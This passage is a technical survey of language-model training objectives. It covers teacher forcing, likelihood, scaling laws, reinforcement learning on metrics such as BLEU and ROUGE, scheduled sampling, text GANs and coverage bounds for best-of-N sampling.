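Teacher forcing was an addition to this algorithm. Whenever an output unit had a target value, Williams and Zipser used that value instead of the unit's actual output in later computation. They measured the error before making the replacement, since otherwise there would be no error to learn from. They described the technique as already in frequent use. The name also predates their paper, since Barak Pearlmutter's *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1988) lists teacher forcing among the extensions of his method.

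Teacher forcing was meant to make learning faster and more reliable. If a network trained to produce a sine wave drifts half a cycle out of phase, it gets a large error at almost every step, even if the shape of its wave is perfect. Feeding the network the correct value in place of its own output keeps it close to the target path, so the error reflects its next move rather than accumulated drift. Williams and Zipser reported a dramatic reduction in training time, although other researchers had difficulties with networks with more hidden units.

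| | Williams and Zipser, 1989 | Language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a continuing stream of numerical signals | texts of limited length, divided into tokens |
| Error | squared difference from the target value | negative log-probability of the recorded token |
| What training replaces | outputs of units that have a target at that moment | every earlier token |
| Internal state | recurrent units carry it forward in time | a transformer has no recurrent state in training |
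| Main benefit | faster, more stable learning | all positions in one pass |

In an autoregressive model, teacher forcing follows directly from maximum likelihood, because every factor in the chain rule depends on the recorded prefix. By 2016, when *Professor Forcing* proposed a modification of the method, researchers working on recurrent networks were using "teacher forcing" as another name for maximum-likelihood training.

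Modern implementations are simple. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the targets are the inputs shifted by one position. The motive of 1989 still applies, though. *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) gives parallel computation as one advantage of teacher forcing, and adds that an untrained network predicts too poorly for its own outputs to be useful as context. It also advises against using true prefixes throughout training, because the network is then never trained on contexts that contain its own errors.

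### Neural networks inherit the objective

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, kept the training objective of n-gram models but replaced the table of counts with a neural network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so nearly every sequence a model processes is new. Their network represented each word as a list of numbers, learned along with the rest of the model, and could treat a new sentence like similar sentences in its training data.

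In "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" (2003), Bengio et al. trained a network to maximise the log-likelihood of text, with a penalty on large weights. On the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, their best network reached a perplexity of 252 when they averaged its predictions with those of a trigram model, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model. On news text, the figures were 109 and 117. They did not test whether a speech recogniser or translation system would make fewer errors with the new model. Statistical language modellers already optimised likelihood, and keeping it allowed a direct comparison with n-grams.

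Neural networks were first used in translation to provide one more score in the weighted sum. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained a network to maximise the likelihood of target phrases given source phrases. They added its log-probability to an existing translation system, whose weights were still tuned to maximise BLEU, and BLEU rose from 33.3 to 33.9.

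Engineers normally tuned the weights of conventional translation systems to BLEU. That ended when one network took over the whole task. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. One part of the network turned the English sentence into a list of numbers, and another produced the French translation from that list. The training objective was the average log-probability of the correct translation, but the main result was a BLEU score. Five networks together reached 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional system. A single network reached only 30.6, and the best system in that year's competition had 37.0.

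Sutskever and colleagues presented the likelihood objective without arguing for it over BLEU, and their results gave them little reason to doubt it. Reversing the order of the English words, which brought the first words of the two sentences closer together, lowered perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7 and raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Likelihood training had also just brought a new design close to systems that had been tuned for a decade. Researchers soon tried to train such networks on the metric, but likelihood was now the baseline that any alternative had to beat.

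### Scaling makes the loss a planning tool

After 2018, developers trained general language models on internet text and applied them to many tasks, so they no longer had a single metric to tune for, and cross-entropy did not require one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) then found that the loss fell as a power law in the amount of computation across several orders of magnitude, with an exponent of about −0.05, as long as neither model size nor data was a bottleneck. Ten times as much computation multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

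Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the text's entropy in nats per token, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of its reducible loss therefore came from too little data. The team used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. The third term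 falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which outweighs the increase in the second term from using a smaller model.

A difference this small would be hard to detect with most other measures. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when the model gets half of them right. If a small model solves one problem in 10,000, such a test will usually show no successes, which leaves no basis for extrapolation. Held-out text gives one measurement per token without human judges or sampled outputs, and the loss improves measurably even in models too weak to do anything useful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Such a forecast is valuable for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, whether or not the loss predicts which tasks the model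 will be able to do.

The general form of these laws has held up better than the numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that DeepMind's formula fitted it poorly. Their fit puts the constant at 1.82 and the exponents at 0.35 and 0.37. The constant is an estimate of the entropy, and the two estimates differ by 0.13 nats, more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so it is a weak guide to how much improvement remains. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

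Developers have also moved away from the best balance between N and D for a fixed training budget, about 20 tokens per parameter according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so training them for much longer can save money overall. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. The formula also assumes that every token is new, but high-quality text is limited. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text helped almost as much as new text, but that the benefit of further passes shrank quickly.

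## What happened when models were trained on the task metric instead?

Researchers stopped tuning translation systems to BLEU when they moved to neural networks in 2014, and from 2015 they tried to bring the practice back. They already had REINFORCE but didn't have a way to make it work for a network that chooses among thousands of words at every step.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) identified two faults in the usual training. The first was exposure bias, which arises because the network never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. The second was that engineers trained the network to predict single words but judged it by scores for whole sentences. Over the next four years, some researchers put the metric into the training objective, others changed the prefixes used in training, and a few did both.

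### Moving from likelihood to BLEU in small steps

Ranzato and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network with plain REINFORCE, but it did not converge in a reasonable time because such a network rarely produces output that earns a reward. Likelihood training lowered the perplexity on one of their datasets from about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, to about 50.

Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with ordinary likelihood training and then changes the objective from the end of the sentence backwards:

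1. For each training sentence, the network receives the true words up to the last two or three, and the program applies the cross-entropy loss to them.
2. The network writes the remaining words itself. The program scores the result with BLEU or ROUGE and uses REINFORCE for these words.
3. After several passes through the data, the switch to the network's own words moves two or three words earlier. This repeats until the network writes the whole sentence.

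Early in this schedule, the network only has to finish a nearly complete, correct sentence, and it can find a good ending by sampling. The baseline comes from a small linear model that predicts the reward from the network's internal state.

With greedy decoding, MIXER raised the ROUGE score for news headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, the BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, and the BLEU score for image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. Searching over several candidate sentences also improved the likelihood-trained networks, but they still scored lower than greedy MIXER on two of the three tasks.

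In the main experiment, a network trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.8, worse than the 8.2 from likelihood training alone, while training on BLEU gave 9.3. Raising ROUGE lowered BLEU even though both metrics count words shared with a reference. A higher score on the training metric is therefore weak evidence that readers would prefer the output, and the case for MIXER rested on such scores.

### Minimum risk training

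*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) uses a training objective from older translation systems. "Risk" is the expected error of the output, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward.

For each source sentence, the program samples up to 100 translations, adds the reference, removes duplicates and scores every candidate with a sentence-level version of BLEU. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to q(y | x)^α, scaled so the weights add up to 1. Training raises the probability of candidates that score above the weighted average and lowers the probability of the others.

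Shen and colleagues illustrate training on the task metric with three candidates that score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 averages 0.50, and one that gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 averages 0.83. Likelihood training would raise the probability of the reference without distinguishing a nearly correct candidate from a bad one.

The exponent α strongly affected the results, and the best value was only 0.005. With this value, a candidate 500 million times as probable as another gets only about 1.1 times its weight. Nearly every sampled candidate therefore influences the update, even if the model assigns it a very low probability.

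Training started from the best likelihood model, which had taken about 20 hours to train on 20 processors. Most of the improvement came within another 30 hours. BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, compared with about 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suspected the Chinese–English gain was larger partly because those test sets had four reference translations per sentence, while the others had one.

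Two people also compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. Both preferred the translation from minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and the one from likelihood training in about 23%, and saw no difference in the rest. The sample is small, but a margin this large is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that training on a metric can improve translations for readers.

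Shen and colleagues also trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. This lowered the TER on the validation set from 60.9 to 53.8, but training on BLEU lowered it slightly further, to 53.5. They suggested this might be because outputs were scored one sentence at a time in training but as a whole collection in evaluation.

Researchers later used the same procedure to look for flaws in metrics. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied minimum risk training to metrics that are neural networks. It found that one of them, BLEURT, gave certain sentences high scores whatever the source text was.

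### Learning from errors without REINFORCE

Two other groups used the task score but avoided the noise of REINFORCE. In *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015) trained a speech recogniser to predict the number of errors in each possible transcript. The recogniser then outputs the transcript with the fewest predicted errors.

Write e(y) for the true number of errors in a transcript y, F(y) for the predicted number, y* for the correct transcript and ŷ for the one the recogniser chooses. Then

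e(ŷ) ≤ F(ŷ) + |e(ŷ) − F(ŷ)| ≤ F(y*) + |e(ŷ) − F(ŷ)|.

The first inequality holds because the true number can exceed the prediction by at most the size of the prediction's error. The second holds because ŷ has the lowest prediction, so F(ŷ) is at most F(y*). The correct transcript has no errors, so F(y*) should be zero, and any excess is also a prediction error. So if the predictions for the correct and chosen transcripts are accurate, the chosen transcript must have few errors. In practice the recogniser can't check every transcript, so the result also requires its search to find one with a prediction no higher than F(y*).

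A single score for a whole transcript gives the network little guidance, so Bahdanau and colleagues divided it among the symbols. For any prefix, they computed the fewest errors with which the transcript could still end. The target for each new symbol is the increase in that number. If the correct sentence is "The train left" and the recogniser has output "The train", adding "left" adds no errors and adding "is" adds one. After "The train is", adding "left" adds no further errors, because the one error is already counted. The network therefore gets a sensible target even after it makes a mistake.

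The experiment used 81 hours of people reading newspaper text aloud, and the network wrote its transcripts letter by letter. The new method reduced the character error rate from 6.8% to 5.9% and the word error rate from 19.5% to 18.0%. But speech recognisers normally use a separate language model too, and adding a large one removed most of the advantage. The word error rate was then 9.3% with likelihood training and 9.6% with the new method, which reached 9.1% with a search ten times as wide. The method also needs a metric that makes it easy to compute the fewest remaining errors. This is simple for edit distance, but Bahdanau and colleagues expected it to be significantly harder for BLEU.

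Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, kept the likelihood objective and changed the text it applies to. Instead of always training on the reference y*, the program trains on altered versions of it, and chooses versions with higher rewards more often:

w(y | y*) = exp(r(y, y*) / τ) / Z

loss = −Σ w(y | y*) × ln q(y | x), with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

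Z scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how much the training text differs from the reference. Suppose the reference is "The train left", the only other possible outputs are "The train departed" and "A train departed", and the reward is minus the number of words that differ from the reference. The three weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when τ = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the reference, and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

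The connection with reinforcement learning comes from writing out the KL divergence from the model to w:

KL(q ‖ w) = ln Z − (1/τ) × [expected reward under q + τ × entropy of q]

Minimising this divergence is therefore the same as maximising the expected reward with a bonus for varied output. Reward-augmented likelihood minimises KL(w ‖ q), which swaps the two distributions. Both divergences are zero only when q equals w, so a model flexible enough to match w has the same optimum in either direction, but a less flexible model may not. The swap lets the program sample from w, which stays fixed, instead of from a model that changes during training. Norouzi and colleagues could therefore start from random parameters and prepare the altered sentences in advance.

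On a standard speech test, the phone error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four runs. On English–French translation, the average BLEU score rose only from 36.5 to 36.9. The best temperature for speech was so high that the network was almost never trained on an unaltered reference.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reward. The translation experiment counted replaced words instead of using BLEU. By that count, "The train departed" and "The train arrived" are equally far from the reference, although only one is a correct translation. Training on many altered sentences may also have helped by making the network less confident in its exact training data and so reducing overfitting.

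### Higher scores without happier readers

Google tested training on the task metric with a much stronger translation system. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), its engineers trained a network by likelihood for about six days on 96 processors, then for about three more days on a mixture of likelihood and expected reward.

GLEU was designed as a substitute for BLEU, which works badly on single sentences. It counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides that count by the total number of such sequences in the output and, separately, in the reference. The score is the smaller fraction. If the reference is "The train left", the output "The train departed" shares three of six sequences ("The", "train" and "The train") and scores 0.5. "The train arrived" also scores 0.5, although its meaning is wrong.

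Google's engineers then asked human raters to score 500 English–French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Eight neural networks, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| The same, after training on the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 points but did not raise the human rating. The engineers offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, the gain in BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not measure what readers value. Their data can't distinguish between these. On English–German, reward training raised BLEU on the development data by about 0.4 but slightly lowered it on the test set for single networks. The engineers left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

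A simpler fix also achieved part of the gain in BLEU. A search for the most probable sentence favours short outputs. Google's engineers corrected for this and for untranslated source words during the search, which raised the likelihood-trained network's score from 30.3 to 31.4 on the development data. The same corrections raised the reward-trained network's score only from 32.0 to 32.2. The gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8, so a small change to the search could also provide about half of the gain from training on the reward.

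Shen and colleagues found that people clearly preferred translations from the metric-trained model. The quality of the starting models may explain why their result differed from Google's. On the same English–French test set, their likelihood-trained model scored about 30 BLEU and a single Google network about 39. A weak model makes more obvious errors, such as missing or repeated phrases, and correcting them both raises BLEU and pleases readers. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and the two groups also used different language pairs for their human comparisons.

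Training on the metric alone made summaries less readable. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles of up to 800 tokens. At each training step, the network produced one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The second summary's ROUGE score was the baseline, so the network learned only from the difference between the two scores.

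| Training | ROUGE-1, CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 |
| Reward only | 41.16 |
| Likelihood and reward mixed | 39.87 |

Human readers found the reward-only summaries the least readable, even though these had the highest ROUGE-1 score, and preferred those from the model trained on a mixture of reward and likelihood. Paulus and colleagues had expected something like this, since a network can raise its ROUGE score with fragments that match the reference but don't form good sentences. They had added the likelihood term because a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does. In this experiment, likelihood was a useful second proxy that reduced the loss of readability from training on ROUGE alone.

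### Did the reward cause the gains?

Translation models improved on the task metrics when trained with reinforcement learning. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) called the training unstable but reported the best result up to then on a standard Chinese–English test. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether such gains came from the reward.

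Part of their argument is a proof that the common version of minimum risk training, which rescales the weights within a sample of candidates, does not optimise the expected reward. An extreme case makes this plausible. If the program draws a single candidate and leaves out the reference, the candidate's weight is 1 whatever the model's parameters are. The gradient is then zero, even though the expected reward depends on the parameters.

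Choshen and colleagues also argued that REINFORCE would take far too long to correct a serious mistake. If the right word has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.4, the model samples the right word often and can soon reverse their order. But it hardly ever samples a right word with a probability of 0.00001. So in practice, the method mostly helps where likelihood training has already put the right word near the top.

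In their most surprising experiment, Choshen and colleagues gave every translation the same reward. BLEU still improved about as much as with a real reward. A constant reward has an average gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline does. But each update raises the probability of the words the model happened to sample, which makes the model more likely to sample them again. The distribution can therefore concentrate on a few words, and Choshen and colleagues suspected that this concentration, not the reward, explained much of the gain in BLEU.

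*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) repeated the tests in more settings, including some where the model had to adapt to a new kind of text and its starting probabilities were a worse guide. The reward did make a difference there, particularly with wider sampling and well-scaled rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) traced part of the difficulty to vocabulary size, and found that reinforcement learning worked better when the model had fewer words to choose from.

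These results are reasonably consistent. When a model is already close to the right translation, a small gain in BLEU is poor evidence that it learned from the reward, and a good way to check is to compare it with a model trained on a constant reward. The 2021 results show that the weakness isn't inherent in the gradient.

### Letting the model read its own words

Other researchers tried to remove exposure bias without training on the metric. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) sometimes fed the network its own words during training. At each position, the network receives the true previous word with probability 1 − ε and the word it has just generated with probability ε. The target is always the next word of the reference. Training begins with ε near zero, which is nearly the same as ordinary teacher forcing,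 and gradually raises it. They used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image captioning competition.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the fixed target is a weakness. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the program trains the network to write "walk" again.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling, unlike maximum likelihood, is not a consistent objective. An objective is consistent if, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its optimum is the true distribution.

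A tiny language in which half the texts are AB and half are CD illustrates why. A model that has learned the first position correctly starts with A or C with equal probability. Suppose that, at the second position, the program always feeds in the model's own first token (ε = 1). The program draws this token without looking at the reference, so the input is equally likely to be A or C whether the target is B or D. The input therefore contains no information about the target, and the best prediction after either A or C is B half the time and D half the time. The trained model writes AB, AD, CB and CD equally often, so half of its texts, AD and CB, don't exist in the language.

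For smaller values of ε, the model sees A together with the target B in a share (1 − ε)/2 + ε/4 of all cases, and A together with the target D in a share ε/4. Since it sees A in half of all cases, the best prediction is

q(B | A) = 1 − ε/2 and q(D | A) = ε/2.

| Probability ε of feeding in the model's own token | Texts that are AD or CB |
|---|---|
| 0 (teacher forcing) | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
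| 1 | 50% |

More data doesn't help, because these are the optimal predictions for this objective. Teacher forcing learns the language perfectly.

The example is deliberately harsh, since only the first token determines the second. In translation, the source sentence narrows the choice at every position, and the model's own word often matches the reference word. Ranzato and colleagues included scheduled sampling in their comparison under the name Data as Demonstrator. It raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.1 and the caption score from 27.8 to 28.2, but lowered the headline-generation score from 13.0 to 12.2. An inconsistent objective can evidently still be useful, particularly if training stops before ε gets large. But any improvement then depends on choosing a good schedule, and Bahdanau and colleagues remarked that nobody had given the method a clear theoretical motivation.

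### Training against a second network

*Professor Forcing* (2016) described a way to train a model on its own words without pushing it towards a particular next word. The method runs a recurrent network twice, once with true prefixes and once with the network's own. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two runs by the first network's internal states. The first network learns to predict the text as usual and to make its two runs indistinguishable.

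This avoids the trouble with "I took a walk", because the objective only requires the network's internal behaviour in free-running generation to match its behaviour when it reads real text. It doesn't specify which word should come next. The method improved the likelihood of held-out text and the quality of long samples. It kept cross-entropy in the objective, though, and added a second network and a pass in which the model has to generate its text word by word.

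Generative adversarial networks (GANs) went further and dropped the comparison with a particular reference text. A generator writes text, and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from human writing. The generator gets a reward when the discriminator classifies its text as human. This was attractive because it required no hand-written metric and trained the generator on its own output from the start.

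GANs had recently produced striking images, but *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains that they don't transfer easily to text. An image generator can learn from the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel. A text generator picks discrete tokens, which block that gradient. Many text GANs therefore used REINFORCE, with the discriminator's output as the reward, so they had the same noisy gradients and also had to start from a likelihood-trained model. Their reward also kept changing as the discriminator learned.

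For a while, papers on text GANs reported better samples than those from likelihood training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that many of these evaluations measured the quality of the samples but not their variety, so a generator could do well by repeating a few safe sentences.

A likelihood-trained model can also trade diversity for quality without retraining, by dividing its scores by a temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks likely options more often and its texts become more alike. Caccia and colleagues measured quality and diversity at a range of temperatures. At every level of diversity, the likelihood models produced higher-quality text than the GANs in the study. Adversarial training had appeared better because low-diversity GANs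 were compared with likelihood models at their default temperature.

### Why likelihood survived

The alternatives failed for different reasons, and some of them did not fail at all by their own measure.

| Method | Where training started | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MIXER | A likelihood-trained network | Only as good as the metric, and a delicate schedule |
| Minimum risk training | A likelihood-trained network, in practice | Only as good as the metric, and up to 100 samples per sentence |
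| Task loss estimation | No likelihood stage | Needs a metric that splits into steps, and gained little with a language model |
| Reward-augmented likelihood | Random parameters | Small gain in translation, from a crude reward |
| Scheduled sampling | Teacher forcing, then a gradual change | Wrong optimum, and slow generation during training |
| Professor forcing | Likelihood remains in the objective | A second network, and slow generation during training |
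| Text GANs | Usually a likelihood-trained network | Unstable training and less varied text |

A method that starts from a likelihood-trained network can at best add a stage to likelihood training, not replace it. Engineers will adopt that stage only if it improves the product. Google's engineers tested this with human raters and found no improvement.

Meanwhile, better networks and more data brought much larger gains under the old objective. On the English–French test, the score of a single likelihood-trained network rose from 30.6 in 2014 to 38.95 for Google's system two years later. Reward training raised that system's score by only about one point. Researchers with limited time therefore had good reason to improve the network rather than change the loss.

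The transformer, introduced in 2017, made the alternatives even less attractive, because any method that feeds the model its own words gives up training on all positions at once. Duckworth and colleagues proposed their parallel version of scheduled sampling for this reason. Reward-augmented likelihood would have kept the speed, but like the other metric-based methods it needs a reference and a meaningful score for each output. General language models train mostly on web pages and books, where counting the words shared with the original is a poor way to judge whether a different continuation is good.

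## What does a low cross-entropy guarantee about usefulness?

If a model's loss is low enough, its short outputs are guaranteed to be nearly as useful as the recorded text. This guarantee extends to outputs of a thousand tokens only if the model is almost perfect. Theorists have therefore looked for a weaker property that likelihood training does provide, and other researchers have measured how task scores change as the loss falls.

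### A bound that holds for every utility function

Let p be the distribution of recorded outputs for some input, q the model's distribution, and r(y) a utility between 0 and 1. The difference between their average utilities is

Σ p(y) × r(y) − Σ q(y) × r(y) = Σ [p(y) − q(y)] × r(y).

The difference in average utility between p and q is largest when the utility r is 1 for every output that p makes more probable than q does, and 0 for all others. The difference is then the total probability by which p exceeds q on those outputs, which is called the total variation distance (TV). TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. Swapping p and q gives the same limit in the other direction, so the model's average utility is within TV of the data's for any utility function with values between 0 and 1.

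The loss does not determine TV, but Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the KL divergence:

|average utility of the data − average utility of the model| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

The KL divergence here is for the whole output, summed over its tokens. Suppose the model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy of the data.

| Length in tokens | KL divergence in nats | Largest possible difference in utility |
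|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 (no information) |

Suppose the KL divergence between the data and the model is 0.01 nats per token. If 95% of the recorded translations are acceptable and each is 20 tokens long, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that at least 63% of the model's translations are acceptable too. The inequality limits the difference between the two averages to √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at 200 tokens. Averages between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information from that length on. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence would have to be 0.00002 nats per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the limit with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never reaches 1 but doesn't help much, since it is already 0.99998 at 10 nats, the total for 1,000 tokens at the original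 rate.

Nobody can check whether a real model meets such a condition, because the entropy of text is unknown. The two estimates of it from the Chinchilla data differ by thirteen times the 0.01 nats assumed in the table. The loss is an upper limit on the KL divergence, since entropy is never negative. But the loss is nearly 2 nats per token, which makes the bound almost uninformative after a single token.

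### Equal losses, unequal doses

Suppose a medicine leaflet always contains the sentence "Take one 5 mg tablet." One model writes "50" instead of "5" half the time. Another always gets the dose right but writes "pill" instead of "tablet" half the time. Both are otherwise perfect, so each gives the leaflet's sentence a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats. The sentence never varies, so its entropy is zero and the KL divergence is also 0.693 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, utility can drop by at most 0.59. The first model's utility to the patient drops by 0.5, while the second's doesn't drop.

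In a longer text, the dangerous error hardly affects the average loss. In a 1,000-token leaflet, the wrong dose adds 0.0007 nats per token. A new version of the first model could correct the dose completely and still have a higher loss if it gave every other token 0.1% less probability.

The wrong dose matters less if a program can check each output and sample again when it finds an error. Ten samples from the first model include at least one correct sentence 99.9% of the time. Repeated sampling only requires that the model give good outputs enough probability, so the model's distribution doesn't have to be close to the data's.

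### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this requirement into a definition. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is pass or fail, the success rate is pass@N. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N,

for an input x and an output y drawn from the data. Despite the name, a low value is good. It is the share of recorded outputs whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their true probability.

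For example, suppose mathematicians solve a problem in three ways, and the model has learned to prefer the most common one.

| Solution | True probability p | Model's probability q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.099 | 3.03 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |

Here Cov₂ is 0.4, because the ratio is at least 2 for solutions B and C. Cov₁₀ is 0.1, and Cov₂₀₀ is zero. The KL divergence is 0.55 nats. Unlike that single number, the coverage profile shows whether the model slightly neglects many solutions or almost excludes a few.

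The profile limits how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of a reference distribution, such as the solutions of a competent mathematician. For a ratio M and a small number ε, if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the average reward of best-of-N sampling is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the reference. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 922 samples are enough.

Good coverage is also necessary if sampling is to work for every reward function. Suppose the reward is 1 for outputs whose probability under the reference is at least 2N times their probability under the model, and 0 for all others. The reference then succeeds with probability Cov₂ₙ. A single sample from the model succeeds with probability at most Cov₂ₙ/(2N), so the probability that at least one of N samples succeeds is at most Cov₂ₙ/2. The model therefore falls short of the reference by at least Cov₂ₙ/2.

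This reward function is a worst case, and an actual task may be less strict. A model that always writes "pill" where the data have "tablet" covers none of the recorded sentences, but the substitution does patients no harm. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too strict for this reason, and suggest counting only the final answer in reasoning tasks.

The data must also contain good outputs. If only a tenth of the recorded outputs are correct, the shortfall can be ten times the share of recorded outputs that the model fails to cover, because all the outputs it misses might be correct.

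### From loss to coverage

A low KL divergence implies good coverage. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), and the profile measures how often ln(p/q) is at least ln N. If ln(p/q) were never negative, it could reach ln N in at most a share KL / ln N of cases, since otherwise the average would be higher. It is negative wherever the model gives an output more than its true probability. Allowing for this lowers the denominator by 1:

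Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1) = KL / ln(N/e), for N greater than e.

To lower this limit to 0.1, N must be about 20 for the 20-token outputs with a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, and about 7 × 10⁴³ for 1,000 tokens and 10 nats. The bound therefore suggests that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with output length.

The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so a better proof couldn't improve it in general. Training also doesn't reliably keep the KL divergence small. *The Coverage Principle* constructs a class of one-parameter models in which the divergence grows with sequence length. For any method of choosing a model from this class, there is a data distribution for which the KL divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the sequence length and n is the number of training sequences.

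Coverage can still be good when the KL divergence is huge. Suppose a coin lands on its rare side once in 1,000 tosses, and a model learns this probability from 100 recorded tosses. The chance that the rare side never appears in the data is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, maximum likelihood estimates its probability as zero, which makes the expected loss and the KL divergence infinite. But the model fails to cover only the rare side, which comes up once in 1,000 tosses, so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N.

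With 10,000 recorded tosses, the rare side should occur about ten times. With a probability of about 97%, it occurs at least five times, and the estimate is then at least half the true value. In that case no outcome has a ratio above 2, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 2. The coverage failure is at most on the order of 1/n with few tosses, because the model misses only the rare side, and also with many tosses, because it then learns that side well enough. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so close to zero that a few rare outputs account for most of the KL divergence.

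### Why coverage improves faster than the loss

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* extends the coin example to general classes of models. Let q be the model in the class that gives the highest likelihood to n training outputs. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1 / ln N) × min over ε of [ln K(ε)/n + ε] + [ln K(c × ln N) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

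K(α) measures how varied the class is. It is the smallest number of reference models needed for every model in the class to be within α of at least one of them in the log-probability of every output. The constant c is fixed. The first term depends on fine differences between models, but the factor 1/ln N shrinks it as N grows. The second term depends only on coarse differences, on the scale of ln N. The variety of the class therefore matters less as N grows.

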